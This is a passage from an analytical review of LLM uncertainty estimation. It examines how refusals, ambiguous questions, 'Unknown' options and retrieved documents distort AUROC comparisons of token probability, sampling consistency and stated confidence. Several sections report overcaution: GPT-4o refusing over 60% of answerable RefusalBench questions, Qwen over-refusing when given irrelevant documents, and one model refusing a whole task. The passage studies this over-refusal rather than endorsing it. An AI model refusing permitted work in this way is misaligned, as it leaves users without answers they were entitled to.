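The formula for selection on a hidden variable gives a rough estimate of how much refusals affect the test. If we assume normal distributions throughout, as the Refusal Index does, the results for GPT-4o imply a correlation of about 0.53 between token confidence and being right, −0.45 between token confidence and the tendency to refuse, and −0.16 between the tendency to refuse and being right. Refusing 56.6% of the questions would lower the first correlation only from 0.53 to 0.52, because GPT-4o's refusals in this experiment had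 little to do with its errors.

If GPT-4o's refusals had tracked its errors as well as Claude Sonnet 4's did (a correlation of −0.54 between the tendency to refuse and being right), its correlation for token confidence among attempted answers would have fallen to about 0.44. When a model tends to refuse the questions it would get wrong, a weak correlation among its attempted answers is therefore partly a result of those refusals.

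An evaluator can avoid this problem by first collecting an answer and an external score for every question, without letting the model refuse, and then recording refusals in a separate run, as Kumaran and colleagues did. The evaluator can then compute the score's AUROC for all questions and for those the model later attempted. The difference is the effect of the refusals. The public data from Kumaran and colleagues should allow this comparison for token confidence. Sampling consistency would require several forced answers to each question. Long answers such as biographies would require a prompt that gets the model to write about someone it would normally decline to describe.

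## Experiments on refusals with other causes

Models would have correctly answered many of the questions they refused, possibly because they refused for reasons other than doubt about the answer. A model may refuse because the question rests on a mistake, the prompt offers "Unknown" as an option, the supplied documents are irrelevant, or the topic is sensitive. An evaluator who assigns maximum uncertainty to all of these refusals will mislabel some of the data.

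### A classification of refusals by cause

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) proposes 16 categories of refusal in two groups. A model "should not" answer if doing so would, for example, break the law, invade someone's privacy or go against the developer's instructions. It "cannot" answer if it lacks a skill, can't handle the format, or receives a question with an invalid premise or missing information. Information can be missing because the event happened after the training data ended, nobody knows the answer, the fact was never in the training data, or the user left out something essential, such as the program they want fixed.

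The categories can overlap, so von Recum and colleagues allow several labels for one refusal. For example, a text-only model has two sufficient reasons to decline to draw a violent image, since it can't produce images and the requested content is violent.

### Answerable questions and correct answers

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence in its answer also indicates whether the question has an answer. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters gave short answers to questions from SelfAware, a dataset that mixes factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Each model received 150 questions of each kind (120 for Qwen2.5-3B). Wagner sorted each model's questions into answerable ones it got right, answerable ones it got wrong, and unanswerable ones.

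He then trained simple classifiers, called readouts, on two external scores: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token. One readout learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, and another to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, using 500 sound questions and 500 that rest on a false premise. The table gives the AUROC for each task.

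| Model | Right or wrong answer (SelfAware) | Answerable or not (SelfAware) | Sound or false premise (CREPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Token probabilities detected wrong answers fairly well for four of the five models, but they detected false premises little better than guessing. The models answered questions with false premises as fluently as those with sound premises.

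The SelfAware samples are small. The models answered only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions correctly, which leaves about 20 to 35 correct answers per model in the test half of the data. The 95% interval for Qwen2.5-14B's 0.64 is 0.51 to 0.76.

The models' low accuracy also helps explain the weak results for answerability. Gemma's average confidence was about the same on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong, and much higher on those it got right. The AUROC for answerability averages two AUROCs, one for separating right answers from unanswerable questions and one for separating wrong answers from them, weighted by the shares of right and wrong answers. If confidence follows a bell curve with equal spread in each group, Gemma's published averages give about 0.73 for right answers and 0.45 for wrong ones. Since only 28% of its answers were right, the weighted average is 0.53,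 close to the reported 0.56. A model with the same confidence levels that got 90% right would reach about 0.70 without being any better at recognizing unanswerable questions. Nobody graded the answers on CREPE, so the same check isn't possible there.

Some unanswerable questions do produce low confidence. When Wagner asked Gemma about made-up countries, token probabilities separated these questions from ones about real countries, with an AUROC of 0.90. Unfamiliar names apparently lowered the model's confidence.

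Readouts trained on the models' internal activations did far better on SelfAware, predicting answerability with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier that used only the words of the question, without a language model, reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions differ in vocabulary and subject. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same forum, wording alone gave 0.59 and activations gave 0.69 to 0.73. The models probably represent something about answerability internally, but this signal is much weaker than the SelfAware results suggest.

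Wagner also combined the two kinds of information in a rule that lets a model answer only if its answer confidence and an answerability score from its activations are both high enough. For Llama, this rule kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the final test, while a threshold on answer confidence alone kept 5. Both rules met the same limits on wrong answers and on answers to unanswerable questions. A single score learned from both signals kept 13. The improvement over answer confidence alone is large, but it is based on 16 right answers and a dataset where a question's wording often reveals whether it is answerable.

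Telling a model to look for false premises didn't produce informative refusals. With an ordinary prompt, Llama explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. Qwen2.5-7B challenged 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound ones. A challenge was therefore weak evidence of a false premise for Llama and no evidence for Qwen.

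### Ambiguous questions and several correct answers

Unlike Wagner, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested scores based on repeated samples. It used 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the first club to win three European football cups becomes ambiguous if it mentions only "those tournaments". The researchers tested 16 uncertainty scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1.

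The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of the ambiguous questions. They usually settled on one interpretation and repeated it, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary questions they got wrong. Questions with several right answers raised the uncertainty, because the samples varied even when each was correct.

Across the five models, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 on questions with one right answer and 0.72 on questions with several. The drop came mostly from the stronger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, but for Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 0.81. The researchers suggest that a small model may know only one of the valid answers and keep repeating it. An external score can therefore look worse on a stronger model even if neither model refuses any questions.

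When the researchers mixed the ambiguous questions with the single-answer ones and counted every answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, the average AUROC was 0.74. If the models had instead asked for clarification on every ambiguous question, only the single-answer questions would have been graded, and the AUROC would have been 0.79. These refusals would have made semantic entropy look better by removing errors that it fails to detect, whereas refusals based on doubt tend to remove errors that it would have detected.

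### Adding an "Unknown" option

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, made models refuse by changing only the list of possible answers. They took 1,000 problems from two logic datasets. Each problem gives some statements and asks whether a conclusion is true or false. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered each problem with the options "True" and "False", then again with "Unknown" added.

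With the extra option, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, from 79% to about 59%. In the most extreme case, GPT-5.4-nano had solved 62% of the problems in one dataset, but chose "Unknown" for 69% of them when given the option. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the rate at which models chose the extra option by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

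When Ling and colleagues removed the option and reran the problems that the models had refused, the models got 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so not all of these were problems the models could solve. If a model knows the answer to a share α of the problems and guesses the rest,

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2

and α is 0.32. By this estimate, about a third of the refusals were on problems the models could solve. The refusals were still informative about errors, because about 91% of the answers the models gave with "Unknown" available were right. Harder problems, which needed more steps of reasoning, also led to more refusals.

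A choice of "Unknown" may not be a refusal here. Both datasets contain problems whose statements neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, for which "Unknown" is the correct answer. The models chose it for 85% of these problems. A model that fails to find a proof for a solvable problem might therefore wrongly conclude that none exists. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had chosen "Unknown" on solvable problems, the models attributed the choice to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. Ling and colleagues read this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that had misjudged the logic would give the same explanation. Whether solvable problems answered "Unknown" stay in the sample depends on whether the evaluator counts the answer as a refusal or as wrong.

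Repeated sampling would not reveal the difference. For 66% of the refused problems, the model chose "Unknown" again in all three further runs, so a consistency score computed from those replies would show no uncertainty.

The effect was very small on four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4% of the time and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The models that Kumaran and colleagues tested declined far more of their multiple-choice questions, but those questions were about obscure facts and came with a false warning that there might be no correct option. Adding an "Unknown" option is evidently not enough by itself to cause many refusals in every format.

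### Retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the documents while keeping the questions the same. They also estimated from repeated answers which questions each model could answer without documents. Refusing one of these questions counted as over-refusal. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

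| Documents in the prompt | Refused | Over-refusal | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 41% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 17% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86% |

The published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 questions, of which Qwen could answer 152 without documents. When given ten irrelevant documents, it refused 54 of those 152 (36%) and 55 of the other 148 (37%). Its refusals were therefore almost unrelated to whether it could answer the question without documents. They might still have reflected its uncertainty after the documents were added, since the documents also led it to wrong answers on many of the questions it attempted.

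Zhou and colleagues left out refusals when they tested external scores. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its grade (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. When they gave Qwen Chinese questions and measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples, the Brier score was 0.25 without documents, 0.26 with ten irrelevant documents and 0.08 when one was relevant. The first two scores are similar even though the irrelevant documents removed over a third of the questions from the sample and made the remaining answers much less accurate. Studies that compare uncertainty scores with and without retrieval need to report the refusal rate in each condition so that readers can tell whether a difference in results comes from the uncertainty score or from a change in the sample.

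Documents can also cause refusals if they are relevant but flawed. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered questions and their supporting texts in six ways, such as adding a contradiction, removing a necessary fact or making a reference ambiguous. The models had answered all the original questions correctly, and some of the changes were slight enough that a model should still answer. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable ones.

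Each model also had to pick a reason for refusing from a list. Models often chose "missing information" when the actual problem was ambiguity or a text that gave the wrong level of detail. An evaluator who sorts refusals by the reason a model gives would therefore group many refusals caused by flawed questions with those caused by gaps in knowledge.

### Sensitive content

Refusals on safety or privacy grounds can look much like admissions of ignorance. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. In one set, for example, one request might be for the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and another for the number of a real private individual. The model should refuse the first because there is no number to know and the second to protect the person's privacy. Each set also includes two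 similar requests that the model should answer.

The difference in internal activations between refusing and answering was similar for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. The similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Classifiers trained to recognize safety refusals from activations also recognized knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals recognized safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which adds ambiguous questions to the comparison, also found that the directions partly overlap. A general refusal signal in the activations therefore doesn't measure doubt.

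In tests on biographies, a model may decline to describe an obscure person because it knows nothing about them or because it treats the request as an invasion of privacy. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reviews research that found safety-trained models also often refuse harmless requests. None of these studies measured how accurate or uncertain the models would have been if they had answered.

### How each cause changes a correlation

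The effect of a refusal on a correlation depends on the answer it replaces. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right, and each answer has an external uncertainty score of 0 (low) or 1 (high). The model is right on 50 of the 60 answers with low uncertainty and 10 of the 40 with high uncertainty. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy is −0.58. The table shows what happens if the model refuses ten of these questions for different reasons.

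| Reason for refusing | Answers the model would have given | Correlation, refusals left out | Correlation, refusals penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the answer | Wrong, high uncertainty | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| Irrelevant documents | Same mix as the other questions | −0.58 | −0.64 |
| Sensitive topic | Right, low uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.60 |
| False premise | Wrong, six with low and four with high uncertainty | −0.67 | −0.72 |
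| Ambiguous question | Wrong, low uncertainty | −0.79 | −0.82 |

The rows simplify the evidence. Qwen's refusals with irrelevant documents were almost unrelated to its prior knowledge, and the models in Wagner's study were about as confident on false premises as on sound questions. The row for sensitive topics rests on the untested assumption that the model knows the answers. Refusals caused by an "Unknown" option would fall between the first two rows, since the refused problems were harder than average but the models could solve about a third of them.

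Penalised scores recover the full correlation of −0.58 only when the model refuses because it is uncertain. They are least accurate for ambiguous questions. The external score would have missed all ten errors on these questions, but the penalty counts each one as detected.

An evaluator should therefore separate refusals by cause before computing a correlation. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of questions about images, provides labels to start from. It separates attempted answers, including hedged ones, from refusals based on insufficient evidence, refusals on safety grounds and generic refusals that give no clear reason. With the generic label, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the cause of an unexplained refusal. But the label for insufficient evidence also covers false premises and ambiguous references, which affect the correlation differently and need their own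 labels.

The reasons models give for refusing are unreliable, so the evaluator should label questions that are ambiguous, rest on false premises, have no known answer or involve sensitive topics before reading any replies. If the prompt may have caused a refusal, the evaluator should run the question again without the extra option or the retrieved documents. If the model then answers, the evaluator can grade the answer and compute its uncertainty, although both results describe the model under the new prompt. The remaining refusals are the most likely to reflect doubt, and forcing the model to answer those questions can show how often it would have been wrong.

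## Comparisons of stated confidence and external scores in weaker and stronger models

The LUQ study concluded that less accurate models that can't express doubt have a greater need for external uncertainty scores. "Need" could mean at least three things. An external score might rank a weaker model's answers better than a stronger model's. It might add more information to a weaker model's stated confidence. Or a warning might be more useful to users of a weaker model because the model makes more errors. Any of these can be true without the others, and each requires different data to test.

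To find out whether a score ranks answers from weaker models better than answers from stronger ones, a researcher needs the score's AUROC for several models on the same questions. Ideally, the models come from one family and answer every question, so that they differ mainly in ability.

To find out how much a score adds, the researcher needs both stated confidence and the external score for the same answers. Added value is then the gain in AUROC over stated confidence alone:

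added value = AUROC(stated confidence and external score combined) − AUROC(stated confidence)

An external score with a higher AUROC than stated confidence adds almost nothing to it if both rank answers in nearly the same order. A score with a lower AUROC can still add a lot if it detects errors that stated confidence misses.

A warning's usefulness depends on how many errors the model makes, how well the score ranks its answers, and what the user does when warned.

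### Ranking answers in weaker and stronger models

An early comparison seemed to favour external scores, especially for a weak model. In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models answer short factual questions and label each answer "certain" or "uncertain". They also sorted the same answers into two groups by average token log-probability, with a cut-off tuned on a fifth of the questions. They then counted how often each method's classification matched whether the answer was right. For Llama 2 7B, token probability matched 73% of the time and stated confidence 45%. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), the figures were 67% and 53%.

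However, Llama 2 got only 30% of the questions right, so labeling every answer "uncertain" would have been correct 70% of the time. Token probability beat that constant label by about 2 points for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, 6 points for GPT-3.5 Instruct and 10 points for ChatGPT. By this measure, token probability was more useful for the more accurate models.

The same correction reverses another of the study's findings, that both kinds of confidence work better on less familiar questions. Ni and colleagues asked models to name a celebrity's parent and to name a child of that parent, which is harder. On the harder questions, ChatGPT got 13% right, and token probability matched correctness 88% of the time, about 1 point better than always answering "uncertain". On the easier ones, it matched 77% of the time, 19 points better than always answering "certain". Llama 2 and Mistral are missing from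 this test because they often refused questions containing names.

A model that states the same confidence for every answer has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. Tao and colleagues used AUROC to compare 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. A single prompt asked for a short analysis, an answer and a percentage confidence, and told the model to hedge if it was unsure, so token probability, numeric confidence and hedging words were all measured on the same response. On average, hedging words had the highest AUROC and the best calibration, both by roughly 10%.

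Larger models usually had better scores of all three kinds, though how well hedging words ranked answers only partly followed this pattern. The main comparison left out sampling methods, but the researchers tested sampling consistency in an appendix, using Qwen3, a family of open models. They drew ten more responses to each question and measured how often these contradicted the original answer. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

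| Model | Right answers | Token probability | Numeric confidence | Hedging words | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

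Sampling consistency ranked answers much better in the larger models, the opposite of what the LUQ study suggests. This is the cleanest evidence on the question, since the models belong to one family and answered the same questions. But agreement on a multiple-choice letter is simpler than agreement between two biographies. A very weak model might also repeat a letter because it is biased toward that position in the list, which would make agreement among its answers less informative.

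The hedging column runs the other way, because the judge rated small models' malformed responses as uncertain. Suppose a model gets 25 of 100 questions right and its hedges are meaningless, but 39 of its 75 wrong answers are malformed and the judge gives them the highest uncertainty. The AUROC is

(39 + 36 × 0.5) / 75 = 0.76

which is what Qwen3-0.6B achieved. A malformed answer is a genuine warning sign, but users can see it for themselves, and it says nothing about whether the model can express doubt.

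Before comparing the scores, the researchers dropped responses if they couldn't extract both an answer and a confidence. This removed about 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B. Dropping responses can distort a comparison in the same way as refusals. Phi-4-reasoning got 91.5% right, compared with 84.6% for DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model, but its three AUROCs were only 0.58 to 0.64. Reasoning models were especially likely to reach the output limit before giving an answer. If Phi-4-reasoning did so mainly on hard questions, that would explain both its high accuracy and its low AUROCs.

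Not all other model families follow the Qwen3 pattern. The AUROC of token probability rose from 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.62 for the 405B version. But it was higher for GPT-4o-mini (0.68) than for GPT-4o (0.65), and higher for GPT-4.1 mini (0.73) than for GPT-4.1 (0.68). Bouchard and colleagues found a similar difference between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on biographies, using agreement among samples.

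More reasoning can also make sampling consistency less useful for detecting errors within a single model. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at low and high reasoning effort on mathematics, physics and psychology questions. For the same number of generated tokens, consistency was a much worse guide to errors at high effort, while stated confidence remained a strong one. At least some of the difference arises because responses are shorter at low effort, so the same number of tokens yields more samples.

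External scores therefore do not, as a general rule, rank weaker models' answers better. They do for some pairs of models, but the largest controlled comparison of sampling consistency showed the opposite.

### What sampling adds to stated confidence

The main experiment by Del and colleagues measured added value directly. They gave 17 sets of questions to gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, all of which reason at length before answering. Each response included a stated confidence from 0 to 100, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They took the most common answer among the samples and scored it with a simple average:

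combined score = 0.5 × (share of samples with that answer) + 0.5 × (their average stated confidence)

When two sampled answers each have a stated confidence of 90%, the combined score is 0.95 if they match and 0.70 if they differ. The second sample can therefore reveal uncertainty that neither stated confidence reflects. The table shows average AUROCs across the three models.

| Subjects | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, two samples | Consistency, two samples | Combined, two samples |
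|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.706 | 0.842 |
| Science and related subjects | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.666 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.633 | 0.749 |

The paper's headline gains are 0.129 in mathematics and about 0.06 elsewhere. These figures compare two samples with one, so they include the benefit of averaging two statements of confidence. When both sides use two samples, the gains are 0.108 in mathematics and about 0.045 in each of the other groups.

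Much of the gain in mathematics comes from AIME, which has only 60 competition problems but counts for a third of the average. Gpt-oss-20b got about 96% of them right, leaving only two or three errors for computing an AUROC. On the other two mathematics sets, with more than 1,300 questions each, the average gain was 0.051. Excluding AIME, a second sample added about 0.05 in all three groups of subjects.

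In every group, the combined score with two samples had a higher AUROC than stated confidence averaged over eight samples. In science, consistency alone was 0.09 worse than stated confidence, but adding it to stated confidence still raised the AUROC. Changing the weights made little difference as long as both signals had some weight. These results suggest that an external score is still useful when a model can state its confidence.

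The comparisons give little evidence that weaker models benefit more from external scores. The next table excludes AIME and shows how much adding consistency to stated confidence helped, with two samples in each case.

| Model | Right answers, mathematics | Added value, mathematics | Right answers, science | Added value, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95% | 0.029 | 82% | 0.046 |
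| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 0.057 | 79% | 0.041 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 92% | 0.068 | 77% | 0.045 |

In mathematics, the least accurate model gained the most, but its accuracy was only three points below the best model's. Including AIME reverses the order, with gains of 0.144 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.076 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The three models' gains were nearly equal in science, where accuracy differed more, and in the humanities, where they ranged from 0.042 to 0.048.

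*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) covers a wider range of models. Its method, DiNCo, has a model rate its confidence in its main answer and in several rival answers separately, then divides the main answer's confidence by the total. If a model is 60% confident that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and also 60% confident that he was born in 1990, DiNCo lowers each score to 50%. It then averages this corrected confidence with sampling consistency.

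| Model | Questions | Corrected confidence | With consistency | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.835 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.019 |
| Gemma 3 4B | TriviaQA | 0.791 | 0.817 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.853 | 0.879 | 0.026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA | 0.662 | 0.762 | 0.100 |
| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.057 |

Consistency added two to five times as much for the two strongest models as for the small models. The difference could come from the questions, because the strongest models answered SimpleQA, which its creators made difficult for leading models, while the small models answered the easier TriviaQA. The confidence in this table is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. This is not quite stated confidence, because users can't see it in the text.

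When Wang and Stengel-Eskin had the two strong models write a percentage instead, adding consistency raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.595 to 0.697 but left GPT-4.1's at about 0.61. Consistency alone reached 0.75 for GPT-4.1, so the samples contained information that the combined score did not use. A good test of whether an external score adds value would fit the weights on separate questions, because a fixed average can make a useful score appear to add nothing.

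Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that use only a model's text, on four models from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5-mini. The models differed widely in ability, with Qwen3-4B answering about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly 90%. No method was best everywhere, but those that combined several signals did well in most conditions. BSDetector, for example, gives consistency a weight of 0.7 and the model's assessment of its own answer a weight of 0.3. Combined methods usually need more calls to the model than asking for a single percentage, so some of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

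External scores therefore add information to stated confidence in both weak and strong models, but nobody has shown that they add more in weak ones. The studies by Del and colleagues and by Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure the gain over stated confidence alone and don't include refusals as a signal. A model that refused its most doubtful questions might leave fewer errors for an external score to catch. The model's accuracy wouldn't be enough to predict how many fewer, since Pan and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's accuracy and how well its refusals track its errors.

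### Why stated confidence misses information

An external score can add more information when it is only weakly correlated with stated confidence. Suppose each of the two has a correlation of 0.30 with whether the answer is correct. The best weighted combination of them has a correlation of 0.32 with correctness if their correlation with each other is 0.8, and 0.40 if it is 0.135.

The lower figure comes from *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that developed LUQ. They asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and compared the ratings with the token probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. When they averaged the ratings and probabilities for each combination of model, task and prompt,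 the correlation was 0.48. A model that gives high ratings overall therefore also tends to have high token probabilities, but its rating on an individual question is only weakly related to the probability of its answer. In the older models that Ni and colleagues tested, the rank correlation across questions was 0.13 to 0.38.

Among base models, which have learned only to predict text, larger models showed a stronger link between stated confidence and external scores. The smaller ones often gave nearly every answer a confidence of 8 or 10, while the larger ones used more of the scale. Among models trained to follow instructions, the link stayed flat or weakened with size, because the larger models' token probabilities were often close to 1. Most people use instruction-trained models, and greater size alone is unlikely to make external scores redundant for these models.

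Two weakly correlated scores might predict errors better together than either does alone, but they might not, since the part they don't share could be noise. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the two kinds of confidence agree, but didn't test whether combining them predicts errors better.

Stated confidence can also vary very little. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The table shows how often each model was right when it had no information about where the texts came from. The confidence figures combine this version with three others that used different prompts.

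| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 68% | 7.0 points | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 88% | 5.7 points | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 62% | 12.6 points | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 8.0 points | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 85% | 7.6 points | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 5.2 points | 0.02 |

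For five of the six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second most accurate, stated confidence was unrelated to accuracy or slightly higher for wrong answers. These correlations may not apply to ordinary questions, because they rest on only three texts, which Lee chose because they defy stereotypes about how people of different ages write. But they show that a fairly accurate model can have uninformative stated confidence, in which case almost any useful external score would add information.

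Lee didn't compute an external score, but agreement between repeated sessions provides a rough one. DeepSeek V4 gave the 17-year-old's text its most common label in 25 of 42 sessions (60%), while its stated confidence averaged 88% across the three texts. Claude Fable 5 gave the text the correct label in 33 of 36 sessions (92%), while its stated confidence averaged 67%. Agreement between sessions would have been a better guide than stated confidence to which model to trust.

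GPT-5.6 Sol refused the whole task in 15 sessions, which Lee excluded from the scores. In twelve of these sessions, the prompt described the texts as answers from a community-college exam. The reason given in some refusals was that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text, which is an objection to the question rather than doubt about a particular answer.

A narrow range of stated confidence doesn't by itself prevent good ranking. A model that gave 88% to every right answer and 87% to every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1. Ranking suffers when many answers share the same value, because tied scores don't rank those answers against each other. Lee's argument that nearly constant stated confidence can't correlate strongly with accuracy therefore holds for a perfectly constant score, but not for every narrow range.

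Ties also limit the thresholds a user can choose. In the data from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, Qwen3-8B gave its highest confidence to so many TriviaQA answers that even the strictest threshold accepted about 24% of the wrong ones. Here too, the confidence was the probability of "Yes", not a written percentage. Two randomly chosen answers had different confidence values 67% of the time, compared with 73% for sampling consistency and over 99% for DiNCo.

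The high values may arise partly because models favour their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, presented the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. The stated percentage was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The larger model showed less of this bias than the smaller one in Llama 3.1 (2 points against 8) but more in Qwen3 (35 against 20) and Gemma 3 (32 against 12). Raising every percentage by the same amount wouldn't change the ranking of answers, but answers pushed to the top of the scale become tied.

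How much an external score adds therefore depends on how informative the model's stated confidence is, which the model's accuracy predicts poorly. Training a model to state its confidence better would raise the baseline that an external score has to improve on.

### How much a warning is worth

An uncertainty score isn't necessarily more valuable for a less accurate model, even though there are more errors to find. Suppose a user has time to check 20 of every 100 answers and picks those with the lowest sampling consistency. The table uses the accuracy and AUROC that Tao and colleagues reported for two Qwen3 models, and assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance.

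| Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Errors found by checking 20 at random | Errors found by checking the 20 most uncertain | Error rate among the other 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60 | 12 | 16 | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30 | 6 | 14 | 20% |

Checking answers selected by the external score finds slightly more errors in the smaller model's answers than in the larger model's, but most of the smaller model's errors found this way would also turn up in a random check. Compared with a random check, selecting answers by the score finds 4 more errors in the smaller model and 8 more in the larger one.

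This result partly reflects the higher AUROC of the larger model, 0.82 against 0.70. The error rate matters as well, in a way that doesn't depend on the bell curves. Let e be the share of wrong answers. Averaged over every possible number of checks, the extra errors found per question, compared with random checking, come to

e(1 − e)(AUROC − 0.5)

For a given AUROC, the average gain per 100 questions is largest when half the answers are wrong. With an AUROC of 0.80, it is 1.4 errors for a model that gets 5% wrong, 6.3 for one that gets 30% wrong and 7.5 for one that gets 50% wrong. It falls to 2.7 for a model that gets 90% wrong, because checking almost any answer finds an error. For Qwen3-0.6B, which got 75% wrong and had an AUROC of 0.63, the gain would be only 2.4.

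The burden of checking answers also matters. Suppose checking an answer is 40% as bad as acting on a wrong one, so that checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 40%. The score then changes what a user does much more for Qwen3-32B than for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B. Without the score, a user of Qwen3-32B should check nothing, since the average error rate is 30%. With the score, they should check the 20 most uncertain answers, about 70% of which are wrong. A user of Qwen3-1.7B should check everything without the score and most answers even with it, since the 80 answers without a warning still have an average error rate of 55%.

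When two models are both right most of the time and a score ranks their answers equally well, warnings based on that score are more useful for the weaker model because it makes more errors. For example, they are more useful for a model that gets 20% of its answers wrong than for one that gets 5% wrong. If a model is wrong more often than right, as Vicuna and several others were in the LUQ study, a better model or a reliable source would help its users more than a warning about its least certain answers.

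## Experiments that train models to state confidence or refuse

An external score may matter more for some models because they are weak or because they don't express doubt. To separate these explanations, researchers can train one model to state its confidence or refuse, then compare it with the version before training, which had nearly the same knowledge. If the external score adds much less after training, the change comes from expressed doubt, not ability. Comparisons between different models can't do this because weak and strong models differ in many other ways.

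Training can also make a model more accurate or its samples more alike, so a good experiment would include a second copy trained only for accuracy and measure the external score on every question, including those the model refuses after training. Several of the studies below do part of this, but none does all of it.

### A reward for honest confidence

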